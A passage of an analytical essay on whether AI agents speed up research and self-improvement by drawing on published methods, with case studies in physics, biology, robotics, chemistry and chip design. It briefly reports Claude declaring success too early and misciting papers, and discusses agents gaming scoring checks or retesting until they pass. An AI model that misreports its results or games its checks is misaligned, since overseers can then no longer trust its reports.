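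Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and called that figure very uncertain too. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). This fits Anthropic's August statement better than the headline figure suggests. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

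The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than at research in general. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

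Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that research did not yet depend mainly on AI working alone, although there were signs that this would soon become more important. A researcher benefits from Claude's reading when they ask it to summarise ten papers and then decide which method to try, or when they have it build a method that a colleague suggested. METR's figures do not separate these uses from ordinary programming, so they do not measure how much of the doubled pace came from published research.

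In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of building an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" toward the 2028 goal. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety report on the model does not mention this. OpenAI's statements are much harder to assess than METR's figures because they don't include a comparable measure of how much faster its research has become.

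### Methods that are not in the literature

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on the report, notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts.

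Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the company's reasons for not publishing details of what was driving the speedup in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR was concerned that AI development might accelerate dangerously, and publishing the details could have made this more likely.

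The company evidently believes that some of its most valuable knowledge is not public, and that a competitor could use a written account of it. However well an agent reads published research, it won't find a method there that a company has kept to itself. This limit fits Yudkowsky's expectation that one project would pull ahead with improvements it didn't share.

The limit applies less to agents working inside Anthropic. Claude writes most of the company's new code, so it probably works every day in files that contain some of these unpublished methods. Internal agents can also learn from notes and failed experiments, as well as from the public literature. If Anthropic is right that publishing an account of these methods would help others go faster, its own agents may already be benefiting from access to them.

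## Methods carried from one scientific field to another

AutoSOTA and Claude Code mostly improved methods on the problems those methods were designed to solve. Carrying a method into another science is harder to test, because an experimenter would have to know beforehand which methods fit which problems. Most of the evidence is therefore case reports, in which scientists describe what happened when they used an AI system on a particular question.

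### Formulas for particle physics

*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), by a physicist at Harvard University, contains the largest set of these reports. It describes a collection of scientific programs that Claude wrote or adapted under human supervision. Anthropic funded the work. The project began with Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict the results of particle collisions. A computer can usually calculate such an integral for given masses and energies. Physicists would rather have a formula that covers every case, but deriving one can be very hard.

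Claude's programs found most of the formulas without doing the integration. An integral's singularities, such as points where it becomes infinite, restrict which functions its formula can contain. Other constraints leave roughly 100 to 1,000 unknown coefficients. To find these, the programs calculate the integral to many digits at sample points and use algorithms that recognise exact constants from their decimals. Given 1.644934066848…, for instance, such an algorithm finds that six times the number is π².

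Schwartz accepted a formula only if it agreed with a separate numerical calculation to at least 30 digits, at points not used to find it. By this standard, Claude found formulas for 30 integrals. Mathematicians and physicists had already solved 15 of them, and Claude's formulas matched all 15 published answers. Schwartz could find no earlier solution for the other 15. These are the better evidence, because Claude may have seen the published answers in training.

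A test this strict nearly eliminates false positives, because a wrong formula has almost no chance of matching 30 digits by luck. Claude also leaves the calculation of every digit to programs, which it selects or writes.

Claude wrote about a hundred programs for the Feynman integrals alone. Some of the toolkit's programs implement methods that other researchers had published without code, which is the task agents found hardest in RECLAIM. Claude's advantages over those agents included an expert to set the targets, an exact test for each result, and more than one attempt.

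### Keeping what one problem taught

Claude's weights did not change during this work. The improvements were in the toolkit and its instruction files, which another model could use without modification. One repair shows how a lesson from one field can help in others.

Ordinary software rounds numbers without tracking the error, which can grow until the answer is worthless. In a sequence that numerical analysts use as a warning, the hundredth term is about 6.000000016, but a program working to 16 digits gives 100. Ball arithmetic avoids this by storing every number with a guaranteed error bound. The toolkit's program produced the requested 16 correct digits of that term by raising its precision from 30 digits to 240.

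The bounds can also become too wide to use. In a calculation on linguistic data, several hundred factors depended on the same quantity. Ball arithmetic treated them as unrelated and gave a range 10²² wide, although the true answer varied by only a few hundred. A standard technique, the centred Taylor form, lets the errors cancel before the program widens the range. Claude turned it into a routine, which was later used on problems in statistics and population genetics.

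This is a small-scale example of the accumulation that writers on self-improvement have in mind. However, Schwartz gives no measure of whether later problems took less time, and people still chose what to work on.

### The same integral in statistics

The link between particle physics and biology is a matter of algebra. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, and someone wants to compare two explanations. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is 1/1024. If the coin has an unknown bias *x*, and every bias was equally likely beforehand, the probability is the average over all of them:

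∫₀¹ *x*⁸(1 − *x*)² d*x* = 1/495

The data are therefore about 2.1 times as probable if the coin has an unknown bias. Statisticians call each of these probabilities the evidence for its hypothesis.

The integral contains a product of simple expressions in *x*, each raised to the number of times an outcome occurred. A Feynman integral can take the same form, with powers that describe the lines in a diagram of the collision. Physicists have rules for calculating one integral from another when their powers differ by one. In statistics, raising a power by one means adding an observation. By this rule, another head in the coin example multiplies the evidence by 9/12, giving 1/660 without a new integration.

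Biologists face larger versions of this integral when they use DNA to work out how species are related. Four species have three possible family trees, each with five branches of unknown length, and the evidence for a tree is an average over all possible branch lengths. Biologists have estimated such averages by random sampling for about thirty years. Schwartz and two evolutionary biologists, Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis, calculated them as exact fractions with a program Claude had written for Feynman integrals. The program needed no changes because counts of DNA patterns took the place of the powers in the physicists' integrals.

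According to UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*, one result was that two of the possible evolutionary trees for humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans are exactly equally probable. Random sampling could only have shown that they were nearly equal. This is a nice demonstration of the exact method, but a biologist choosing between trees would seldom need to know the difference. The method also works only for very small trees, because the computation needed rises steeply with the number of species.

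The statistical side of the connection wasn't entirely new either. In 2009, Shaowei Lin, Bernd Sturmfels and Zhiqiang Xu computed integrals of this kind exactly for small models, and one of Claude's programs uses their method. Schwartz says none of the toolkit's ingredients is new, and that its contribution is to combine them in working programs.

### A 1958 method for Medicare ratings

Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, rates private insurance plans from one to five stars. To set the cutoffs between star ratings on each quality measure, the federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), calls for a clustering method that makes plans within a star category as similar as possible and the categories as different as possible.

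Suppose that four plans score 60, 70, 79 and 90, and the agency wants two groups of similar scores. One common shortcut keeps joining the closest scores or groups. It joins 70 and 79 first and then adds 60, leaving 90 alone. If a smaller total of squared distances from each group's average means greater similarity, the total for this grouping is 180.7. Moving the plan that scored 79 into the upper group with 90 lowers the total to 110.5. The shortcut can't make this move because it never separates scores it has joined.

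In 1958, the statistician Walter Fisher published a method for finding the best grouping by building on the answers to smaller problems. To find the best five groups for a list of scores, it considers each place where the last group could start and adds the best four groups for everything below. It stores those earlier answers to avoid working them out again. For 400 different scores, there are about a billion ways to place the four boundaries, but this method needs only a few hundred thousand comparisons and guarantees that no other grouping does better.

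When applied to Medicare's data, the method changed 34 plan ratings. UA.News reports that the better boundaries could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion between 2025 and 2027. Under the bonus rules, the benchmark rates behind a contract's payments rise by 5% when it reaches four stars, according to Wakely's *Summary of 2025 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2024). Healthcare Dive reports that half a star can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a plan.

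The $1 billion figure is less certain than the 34 changes. Some of the money might move between insurers, and insurers might have behaved differently if the boundaries had been elsewhere. Clustering is also only one step in setting the boundaries. Wakely attributes much of the change in the 2025 boundaries to the removal of extreme scores and to "guardrails", which limit how far a boundary can move in a year. A better clustering method has to work within those rules to save money.

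This example is close to the kind of self-improvement that people are concerned about, because a method nearly seventy years old improved a current system without anyone having to invent anything. Claude very likely learned the method in training, though, since programmers still use it and it appears in many documents. The case is therefore good evidence of transfer, but weak evidence that the transfer depended on looking anything up.

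### Who noticed the connections, and who corrected them

Schwartz's project went through about 400 candidate problems and in three months led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, with 19 coauthors. Claude found many of the connections to other sciences. But according to the summary of Schwartz (2026) in *Claude-shaped science*, these were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable" until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

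NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that Claude produced an exact mathematical result about forests, but an ecologist warned that colleagues would probably meet it "with a shrug". The 30-digit test could not have caught this problem, because the mathematics was right. The ecologist then helped turn the result into a better model.

Specialists were also needed as a check on Schwartz, who can judge Claude's claims in physics but admits to tending to agree with them in unfamiliar fields. In an earlier project on a physics paper, Schwartz found Claude "sloppy enough" that expertise was essential to judge its accuracy (Schwartz, in *Vibe Physics*). Such errors are much more likely to survive in a field where the supervisor can't recognise them. NDTV Profit reports that Claude also declares success too early, misjudges how long tasks will take, and works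 through long calculations when it could have built a faster tool.

Claude is much stronger at the technical steps. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports that it reproduced results from one of Schwartz's papers in about 20 minutes, when writing the code had originally taken Schwartz weeks. If an agent can rebuild methods that quickly, its main limitation is knowing which ones are worth rebuilding.

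The tool also favours older and frequently cited research, which UA.News says may narrow the range of topics it searches for. This could be because Claude relies mainly on what it learned in training, or because heavily cited work is easier to find in a search. Either way, the tool is likely to overlook obscure papers that specialists have also missed, and finding those is how reading widely could help most.

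Not all of the 36 manuscripts came from projects that carried a method from one field to another. One project produced a database of word stress covering 6,072 languages. In another, an AI system checked the data and code behind 4,452 economics papers. Both required a great deal of reading to collect facts or find errors.

Schwartz attributes the successes to the model's breadth of knowledge. Few people know both collider physics and phylogenetics, while a language model knows a good deal about each. This explanation is plausible, and the DNA example supports it, but it concerns training more than access to papers. Running Claude on some of the candidate problems with the literature blocked would help separate the effects of training and access.

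### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system meant to produce hypotheses, in February 2025 and described it in a Nature paper in 2026. Several agents built on Google's Gemini model propose explanations, criticise each other's proposals and rank them. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried the system on a question his group had already answered in work not yet published.

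The question was about pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a phage's tail to get into a new cell. Most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in quite different species. After years of work, Penadés's group had discovered that the shells can attach to tails from different phages, which lets them enter different bacteria. The co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days, and this explanation ranked first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to the group's computer.

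In March 2025, New Scientist reported that the system had been given a paper the group published in 2023, which already showed that cf-PICIs steal phage tails. The researchers then thought a cf-PICI could use only the tails of a phage infecting the same cell, but they later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. New Scientist suggested that the system may have reached the answer because it missed the limitation that had held the researchers back. Penadés agreed that everything had already been published "in different bits", and said that the system had put them together.

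Most of the answer had already been published, but not all of it, which fits Swanson's idea of undiscovered public knowledge. However, the missing step was fairly short, and Penadés had already found and supplied the most important paper. The question also made the task easier, because the person who asked it knew that it had an answer and which observations mattered.

The contrast between two days and several years is also misleading. The group spent much of its time on experiments, without which nobody could have known that the first of the five hypotheses was right. A laboratory starting from the list would still have had to test that hypothesis. Testing it early would have saved time, which could be very valuable, but the laboratory would not have finished in two days.

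Penadés could have learned more by asking the system the same question several times, with and without the 2023 paper. If it had still ranked the explanation first without the paper, the paper would matter less than the critics suppose. Even then, Gemini's training data might have included the paper.

### Robin and an eye disease

The nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse used its own system, Robin, to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Nobody knew the answer in advance. Ali Ghareeb, Benjamin Chang and colleagues reported in Nature in 2026 that Robin's agents had searched the literature, proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, designed experiments and analysed the results. One of Robin's candidate drugs was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed as eye drops for glaucoma.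 In laboratory tests, it made the cells better at clearing debris.

This is stronger evidence than the co-scientist's result in one way, because researchers tested the idea after the system had proposed it. Robin also used the results of one round of experiments to choose drugs for the next, so its success did not come from papers alone. Schwartz places Robin among systems aimed at autonomous science, in contrast to BootLoops, but people carried out the experiments, and Robin was autonomous only in the work a computer can do.

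Results in cultured cells are weak evidence that a treatment works. Many drugs that help cells do nothing for patients, and finding out takes a clinical trial. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis had at least been tested in a small one. Repurposing an approved drug shortens the process because doctors already know something about its safety. Reading published research is well suited to finding such drugs, since the evidence about an old drug is spread over many papers.

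FutureHouse has made much larger claims for its later system, Kosmos, which supposedly does six months of research in a day. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that this figure comes from early users' estimates. These have the same weakness as the surveys of Anthropic's staff, since people who have just watched a system read hundreds of papers may overestimate how much of their own work it has replaced.

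### Answers that were already in print

Sometimes an AI system only needs to find the right document. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used thousands of GPT-5 queries to look for progress on problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They worked from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand of these problems and marks which are open. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems and made progress on eleven others.

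The ten problems had already been solved, and GPT-5 had found the papers that solved them. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers, said that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions in the literature, but argued that this was valuable because searching it is hard.

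Both of them had a point. The announcement was wrong about what GPT-5 had done, because the ten problems had already been solved, though AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that were open. Yet an expert who had maintained the list for years did not know of the ten solutions. A mathematician may solve an Erdős problem in a paper about something else, without mentioning Erdős, so a search for the problem by name finds nothing. GPT-5 had to recognise that a theorem in different words answered the same question, much as the archive's agent has to see that a paper on ward charts could help with logbooks.

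An agent trying to improve itself benefits as much from a forgotten algorithm that makes its software faster as from an equally good one it invents. The Erdős episode is therefore better evidence for the concern than the embarrassment around it suggests, at least for the first of the six steps. The later steps are easier in mathematics than in other fields, because a reader can check a published proof and doesn't have to rebuild or adapt anything.

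In a similar case from art history in 2026, a footnote in a dissertation led to the identification of the artist behind an album from 1808. Few people read a dissertation's footnotes, and a search of titles and abstracts would miss them. Being able to search full texts helps a system more here than being clever about the subject would. But an attribution can't be checked line by line like a proof. Someone who knows the period has to decide whether the footnote is right and whether it refers to the same artist.

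### The missing failures

One sound example is enough to prove that something is possible. BootLoops shows that an AI system can take a program written for physics and use it in biology, and the Erdős papers show that an AI system can find results that specialists have overlooked.

The number of published examples is very weak evidence of how often AI systems succeed, because few people report attempts in which the AI suggested nothing useful. Companies that sell these systems have even less reason to report them. If each laboratory tries an AI system on one problem, ten published successes could come from ten laboratories that all succeeded or from a thousand laboratories with a 1% success rate.

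Schwartz's figures come closer to a count than most. If every manuscript grew out of one of the 400 candidates, about 9% of the candidates led to a manuscript. That isn't a success rate, because Schwartz may never have tried many of the other candidates, and a manuscript may contain a result that its field ignores. The thousands of queries behind the ten Erdős papers are no easier to interpret, since several queries may have concerned the same problem, and many of the problems presumably have no published solution.

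The PaperBenchX benchmark gives an exact failure rate, but only for tasks that its designers chose and knew to be possible. Scientists could get a more useful figure by writing down their questions and what would count as success before they start, then reporting the result for every question. For example, an ecologist, a biologist and a health economist could each have marked which of Schwartz's 400 candidates they cared about before Claude worked on any of them. The number of marked candidates that Claude solved would have been more useful than the total of 36.

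## Published methods applied to robots, laboratories and chips

AI agents can often test a software change within minutes, but physical experiments take longer to repeat. Someone has to put objects back before a robot can try again, and a chemist needs fresh ingredients. In 2026 several teams automated some of this work so that agents could run long series of physical experiments. Their projects are the best evidence so far on whether agents can use published methods to gain physical skills.

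### Robots that practise unattended

In June 2026, researchers from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley described a harness that lets coding agents run the autoresearch loop on real robots (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, *ENPIRE*). They used eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer with one GPU, and its own agent. The agents had unrestricted internet access and could run commands without asking permission.

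In the first stage, people and agents build an environment where a robot can practise by itself. A person describes the task and records a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agent writes a program that tells them apart. For inserting pins into holes, the program combines camera images, the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper. For a cable tie, it checks from two camera angles that the strap has gone through the head, because a miss can look like a success from one angle. The agent also writes routines that return the objects to their starting positions, and people assess the results. Safety limits end an attempt if the robot leaves its permitted range. The grippers limit their own force, so a bad contact makes the arm stall instead of breaking something.

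The agents carry out the second stage without people. They look up papers, choose a method, rewrite the training code, run the robot and study recordings of its failures. They cannot change the scoring or resetting programs, which rules out the most obvious ways to cheat. The agents share their code, so one can copy a change that worked at another station.

The agents improved the robot's controller, the program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. They ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, whose weights did not change. After the pin task, the agents wrote a summary of what had worked, and agents that received it reached a high success rate at inserting graphics cards into a motherboard. Xiao and colleagues had deleted the recordings and the trained controllers before the graphics card task, so only the summary carried over.

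### What the 99% success rate means

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as inserting pins, cutting a cable tie and pushing a T-shaped block into position. They count a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a controller that worked on only 44% of them would score 99% by this measure. They aren't independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of dexterity. That argument is reasonable for a robot sorting pins, but less so for one handling something it could break on the first try.

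The resetting routines also shorten some tasks. In the pin task, they pick up the pin and hold it above the hole, so the controller practises only the insertion. This is an efficient way to learn the hardest part, but the controller's success rate doesn't cover picking up and positioning the pin.

Push-T, a block-pushing task, was much harder on a real robot than in simulation. All three agents solved it in simulation by writing control programs without training a neural network. Claude Code and Codex reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Friction varies between attempts and between robots, so a program tuned to one set of conditions may fail in another. In the later tasks, the researchers encouraged agents to combine hand-written rules with trained controllers.

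### Where the largest gain came from

The agents tried 86 ideas on the pin task. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page gives the gains from five of them, in percentage points of success rate, measured on the team's average best score.

| Change | Gain | Where the agents could have got it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing human demonstrations into reinforcement learning | 3.8 | The starting code already handled data this way |
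| Keeping the controller's actions close to the demonstrations | 10.8 | Published by 2018, and suggested by the prompt |
| Adjusting the strength of that constraint | 0.4 | Tuning |
| Halving the batch size | 0.9 | Tuning |
| Compensating for errors in the motor controller | 1.3 | Probably the robot's own behaviour |

The largest gain came from combining two ways to train a controller. In behaviour cloning, the controller learns to imitate what a person did with the robot. It learns quickly, but has little to go on when it gets into a position the person never reached. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that also trained Faraday, takes many attempts and can produce wild movements along the way. The combined method chooses the action that maximizes

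estimated chance of success − *λ* × (distance from the demonstrated action)²

where *λ* sets how strongly the controller has to imitate. With *λ* at zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very large *λ* it is nearly pure imitation.

Adding an imitation term to reinforcement learning was a well-known technique. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2018), by Ashvin Nair and colleagues, used it to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu, showed that a standard algorithm could match much more complicated methods for learning from recorded data if a similar term was added with a few lines of code. Both papers are widely cited, and GPT-5.5 and Claude almost certainly learned the technique in training.

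The agents hardly needed to remember it either, because they were instructed to study "different algorithms (RL, BC, hybrid)". A hybrid of reinforcement learning (RL) and behaviour cloning (BC) produced the gain. NVIDIA lists three papers under the agents' literature review. One of them, PLD, has the same first author as the ENPIRE paper, and another, CaP-X, shares several authors with it. The researchers had built PLD's training method into the agents' starting code.

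The agents did the later steps well, making the technique work on a real robot and a new task, testing it and keeping it. But they probably did not have to find it in a paper. Xiao and colleagues compared different models and harnesses, and tested an agent that could not view images, but they ran no agents without access to the literature. They had eight identical stations, so they could have blocked access to papers at four of them.

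### How many trials it takes to be sure

One version of the timeline on NVIDIA's page also has a 12.5-point jump labelled only "re-evaluate". If the agents were re-measuring an existing controller, chance or a change in conditions changed the score more than their best idea did.

Small gains are especially hard to confirm on a robot. If a change raises the true success rate from 80% to 91%, an experimenter needs about 160 trials each with the old and new controllers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a rise from 97% to 98% takes about 3,800 trials of each, which would occupy one robot for more than 60 hours at 30 seconds per trial. The gains of around one point in the table could easily be luck, but the gain from imitation is large enough that it probably isn't.

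The agents' target for the pin task was 50 successes in a row. A controller with a true success rate of 99% passes that test about 60% of the time, and one with a rate of 95% passes about 8%. If an agent keeps retesting a 95% controller, the controller will eventually pass.

More robots save time but use more resources. Going from one station to eight cut the time for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, and for Push-T from about five hours to two. Eight robots working for 40 minutes use more than five hours of robot time, roughly three times what the single robot needed. The cost of running the language models rose even faster, because agents in a larger team spent more of their time summarising each other's work while the robots stood idle. The team had more ideas than it could process, which is a form of the problem Weitzman described.

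### Practising in simulation first

Practice on a real robot takes time and risks collisions, and someone has to write programs to reset and score each task. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) at Amazon, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon tried to avoid most of this practice. They had an agent build a rough simulation of a robot's workspace from a photograph and practise there first. The agent invented its own tasks, looked for a weakness, and improved a library of control programs until the weakness was gone. It also rechecked tasks it had already solved, in case a repair had broken something.

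SimEX corrects its simulation after every real trial, because a simulation leaves out whatever nobody thought to model. If a towel slips out of the real robot's gripper but not the simulated one, the agent edits the simulation until the same program fails in the same way. It then tries several fixes to the program in the corrected simulation and picks one for the next real trial.

SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 trials of folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates, with ten minutes on the robot for each task. The best alternative succeeded in three. The difference is too large to be chance, but the trials covered only three kinds of task, and the system's developers chose them. The result weakens the argument that physical skills must be slow to acquire because real trials are slow. An agent needs enough real trials to find where its simulation is wrong, which may take only a few minutes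 for some tasks.

SimEX also includes something similar to publication: several copies of the agent practise separately, and each can read a short description of another's experiments. It may rebuild an idea from the description but cannot copy the code. This is meant to let good ideas spread while the copies continue to work in different ways.

In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues at Peking University (2026) had agents learn mainly from practice on a real two-armed robot. The agents received camera images and basic motor commands, but no calibration or ready-made controllers. One agent planned experiments and another carried them out. They stored facts about the robot, notes on what had failed and why, and working code for later tasks. The success rate averaged 91.1% across eight tasks, including tic-tac-toe and folding a towel. This figure combines attempts made with successive versions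 of the programs during development, so it does not measure how well the finished programs perform.

The finished programs are meant to run without a language model, which makes them faster and cheaper. The exception was plugging in an Ethernet cable, which no program could do alone after ten days of work by the agents, although the robot could do it when an agent made decisions during the attempt. Like the laser builders Collins studied, the agents could do something they had not managed to write down completely.

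Both systems improve mainly by learning from their own experiments. Their results make it more plausible that ENPIRE's agents could have done nearly as well without reading anything, since models this strong already know standard robotics methods. They mostly lack knowledge of the particular robot, table and objects in front of them, and no paper contains that knowledge.

### A chemical reaction in 31 days

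Molecule.one, a Polish company with a robotic chemistry laboratory, let its AI propose what to work on. In October 2026, the company and Google connected the Gemini 4 Argon model to Maria, the AI system that runs the laboratory. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, people asked for promising reagents for a new reaction and for a "one-pot" procedure, in which every step happens in one container.

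Within three days, the system proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common building blocks with a carbon–carbon bond. Many drugs contain structures of this kind. Chemists already had ways to remove a nitrogen atom, including one that Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago reported in Nature in 2021. The system's contribution was to choose a useful target and a way to reach it in one container.

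Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists then adjusted. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report on the project, the experiments produced some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen did not move. Chemists examined the products and found that two starting materials used in almost all the experiments reacted badly with each other. Neither the people nor the AI had foreseen this.

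One of the 384 experiments worked, because it did not use the incompatible pair. After some tests by hand, the chemists had the system plan another round with a substitute ingredient, and 37 of 96 experiments succeeded. In the last round, six of seven experiments gave the intended result. By 1 November, a month after the start, the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials. Inc. Russia reports that the project made 52 compounds, of which 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The main reagent costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative, but nobody has yet tested the method on an industrial scale.

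The first round shows that an accurate verifier can still give an agent too little information. The instruments correctly detected that the reaction had failed, but not whether the idea was wrong or one ingredient was spoiling it. If all 384 experiments had included the incompatible pair, the team would have had much less reason to continue. Running many different experiments at once helped because one happened to avoid the problem, and the chemists' tests then explained the failure.

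The researchers also found that the AI had misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. The laboratory tested the chemistry, so the final reaction works whether or not the citations support it. But the mistakes make it harder to credit the papers with the idea, because a system that cites a paper for something it doesn't contain may be relying on what it learned in training and adding the reference afterwards.

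### How much the chemists did

The project was Molecule.one's second of this kind. In June 2026 it had reported similar work with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that chemists use to form carbon–nitrogen bonds. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes how GPT-5.4 suggested adding TEMPO, a mild oxidant, to a difficult version of the reaction. Across 10,080 experiments, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of ingredients and got higher yields for 11 of them, including eight for which the yield more than doubled.

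The hand-run tests are valuable because they don't depend on the robots or on Maria's analysis. A company co-founder described the use of TEMPO in this reaction as "underexplored", so GPT-5.4 had found a neglected combination of two things chemists already knew about. But people also did a good deal of the work. OpenAI says people wrote the prompts to steer and grade the proposals, chose which proposals to test, made limited corrections to the plans and helped with basic laboratory operations. Knowing how many proposals were rejected would help in judging how much of the success came from people's selection of proposals.

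The June project took three months from first idea to finished preprint, according to *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, a post by one of Molecule.one's founders. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the later project took 31 days. Better models may have helped, but the two reactions differ too much for the comparison to show whether they did.

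The project with Google took a month from start to final result, and in that time the system completed only three rounds of automated experiments. Much of the month went on planning, analysis, and chemists working out what had gone wrong, which limited the pace more than the speed of the robots did. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports that the company ran 12,000 reactions a week, a rate at which 384 reactions take between five and six hours. An agent that could diagnose its own failures would shorten such a project more than faster robots would.

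A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has tried to keep impractical ideas from reaching the laboratory. In *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge* (2025), Daniel Brunnsåker, Ross King and colleagues combined language-model agents with a program that looks for logical patterns in existing yeast data, and with rules about what their equipment could test. Automated instruments then grew the yeast and measured its chemistry. Among other results, they found that glutamate strengthened spermine's effect in slowing the yeast's growth. Rules like these can exclude experiments that the equipment can't run, but they would catch an incompatible pair of ingredients only if somebody already knew the two were incompatible.

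### When the instrument gets it wrong

Physical results also have to be interpreted, and an automated laboratory can make the same mistake in every experiment. The best-known case is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab, built to make new inorganic materials. It planned its recipes using data from the scientific literature, so it was an early attempt to turn published methods into physical results. Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* reported in 2023 that A-Lab had produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days without human intervention.

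Chemistry World's *New analysis raises doubts over autonomous lab's materials 'discoveries'* (2024) reports that the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed the results and concluded that A-Lab had probably discovered no new materials. A-Lab identified its products by how they scattered X-rays, using AI to fit the measured pattern to a proposed crystal structure. Palgrave called the fitting "very beginner" level. The calculations used to predict the materials also assumed that every atom had a fixed place, but in many real crystals, atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. Two-thirds of the predicted materials were ordered versions of known disordered compounds.

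A-Lab's robots may have made their materials well, but the materials were misidentified. Running more experiments would only have added to the list of supposed discoveries. Specialists outside the project noticed the error. An agent that saved A-Lab's recipes for later use would have stored methods labeled with the wrong materials.

This problem is easier with robots, because a camera can show whether a pin is in its hole. But Wang and colleagues found that an apparent failure may come from the robot's movement, the camera's view of the scene or the program that checks for success. An agent that misidentifies the cause will use its trials trying to fix something that already works.

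### The chips that AI runs on

Better chips, unlike a better robot controller, could lead to a more capable language model, because the same money would buy more training. Google has used AI for several years to design parts of its AI chips, called TPUs. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to place a chip's larger components. In under six hours, the network produced layouts that they judged at least as good as human engineers' layouts, and Google used the method on a TPU.

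Other chip designers questioned how much of an advance the method was. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues found that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, often did better. Google objected that they had not first trained the network on other chips and had used far less computing power. Whoever is right, the network could only place components, while people had read the research and chosen the method.

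AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, comes closer to AI improving its own capabilities. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them, so it can work on many kinds of problem. One of its changes removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in a forthcoming chip. The saving was modest because the standard software that turns such designs into circuits had independently found it.

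AlphaEvolve achieved more with the software that runs on the chips. It made one of the core calculations in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut the total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of its own successors. People can give papers to AlphaEvolve as background, but it can propose and test changes without them, and the published results don't show how much of the improvement came from papers, Gemini's training, or trial and error.

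Chip design has a better verifier than robotics or chemistry, because software can often prove that a rewritten circuit gives the same outputs as the old one. Engineers could use AlphaEvolve's faster calculation as soon as they had installed the code, but they can't use a new circuit until the rest of the chip is finished and a factory has made it. If an agent found a much better circuit in a paper, it would probably be a year or more before any AI system ran on it.

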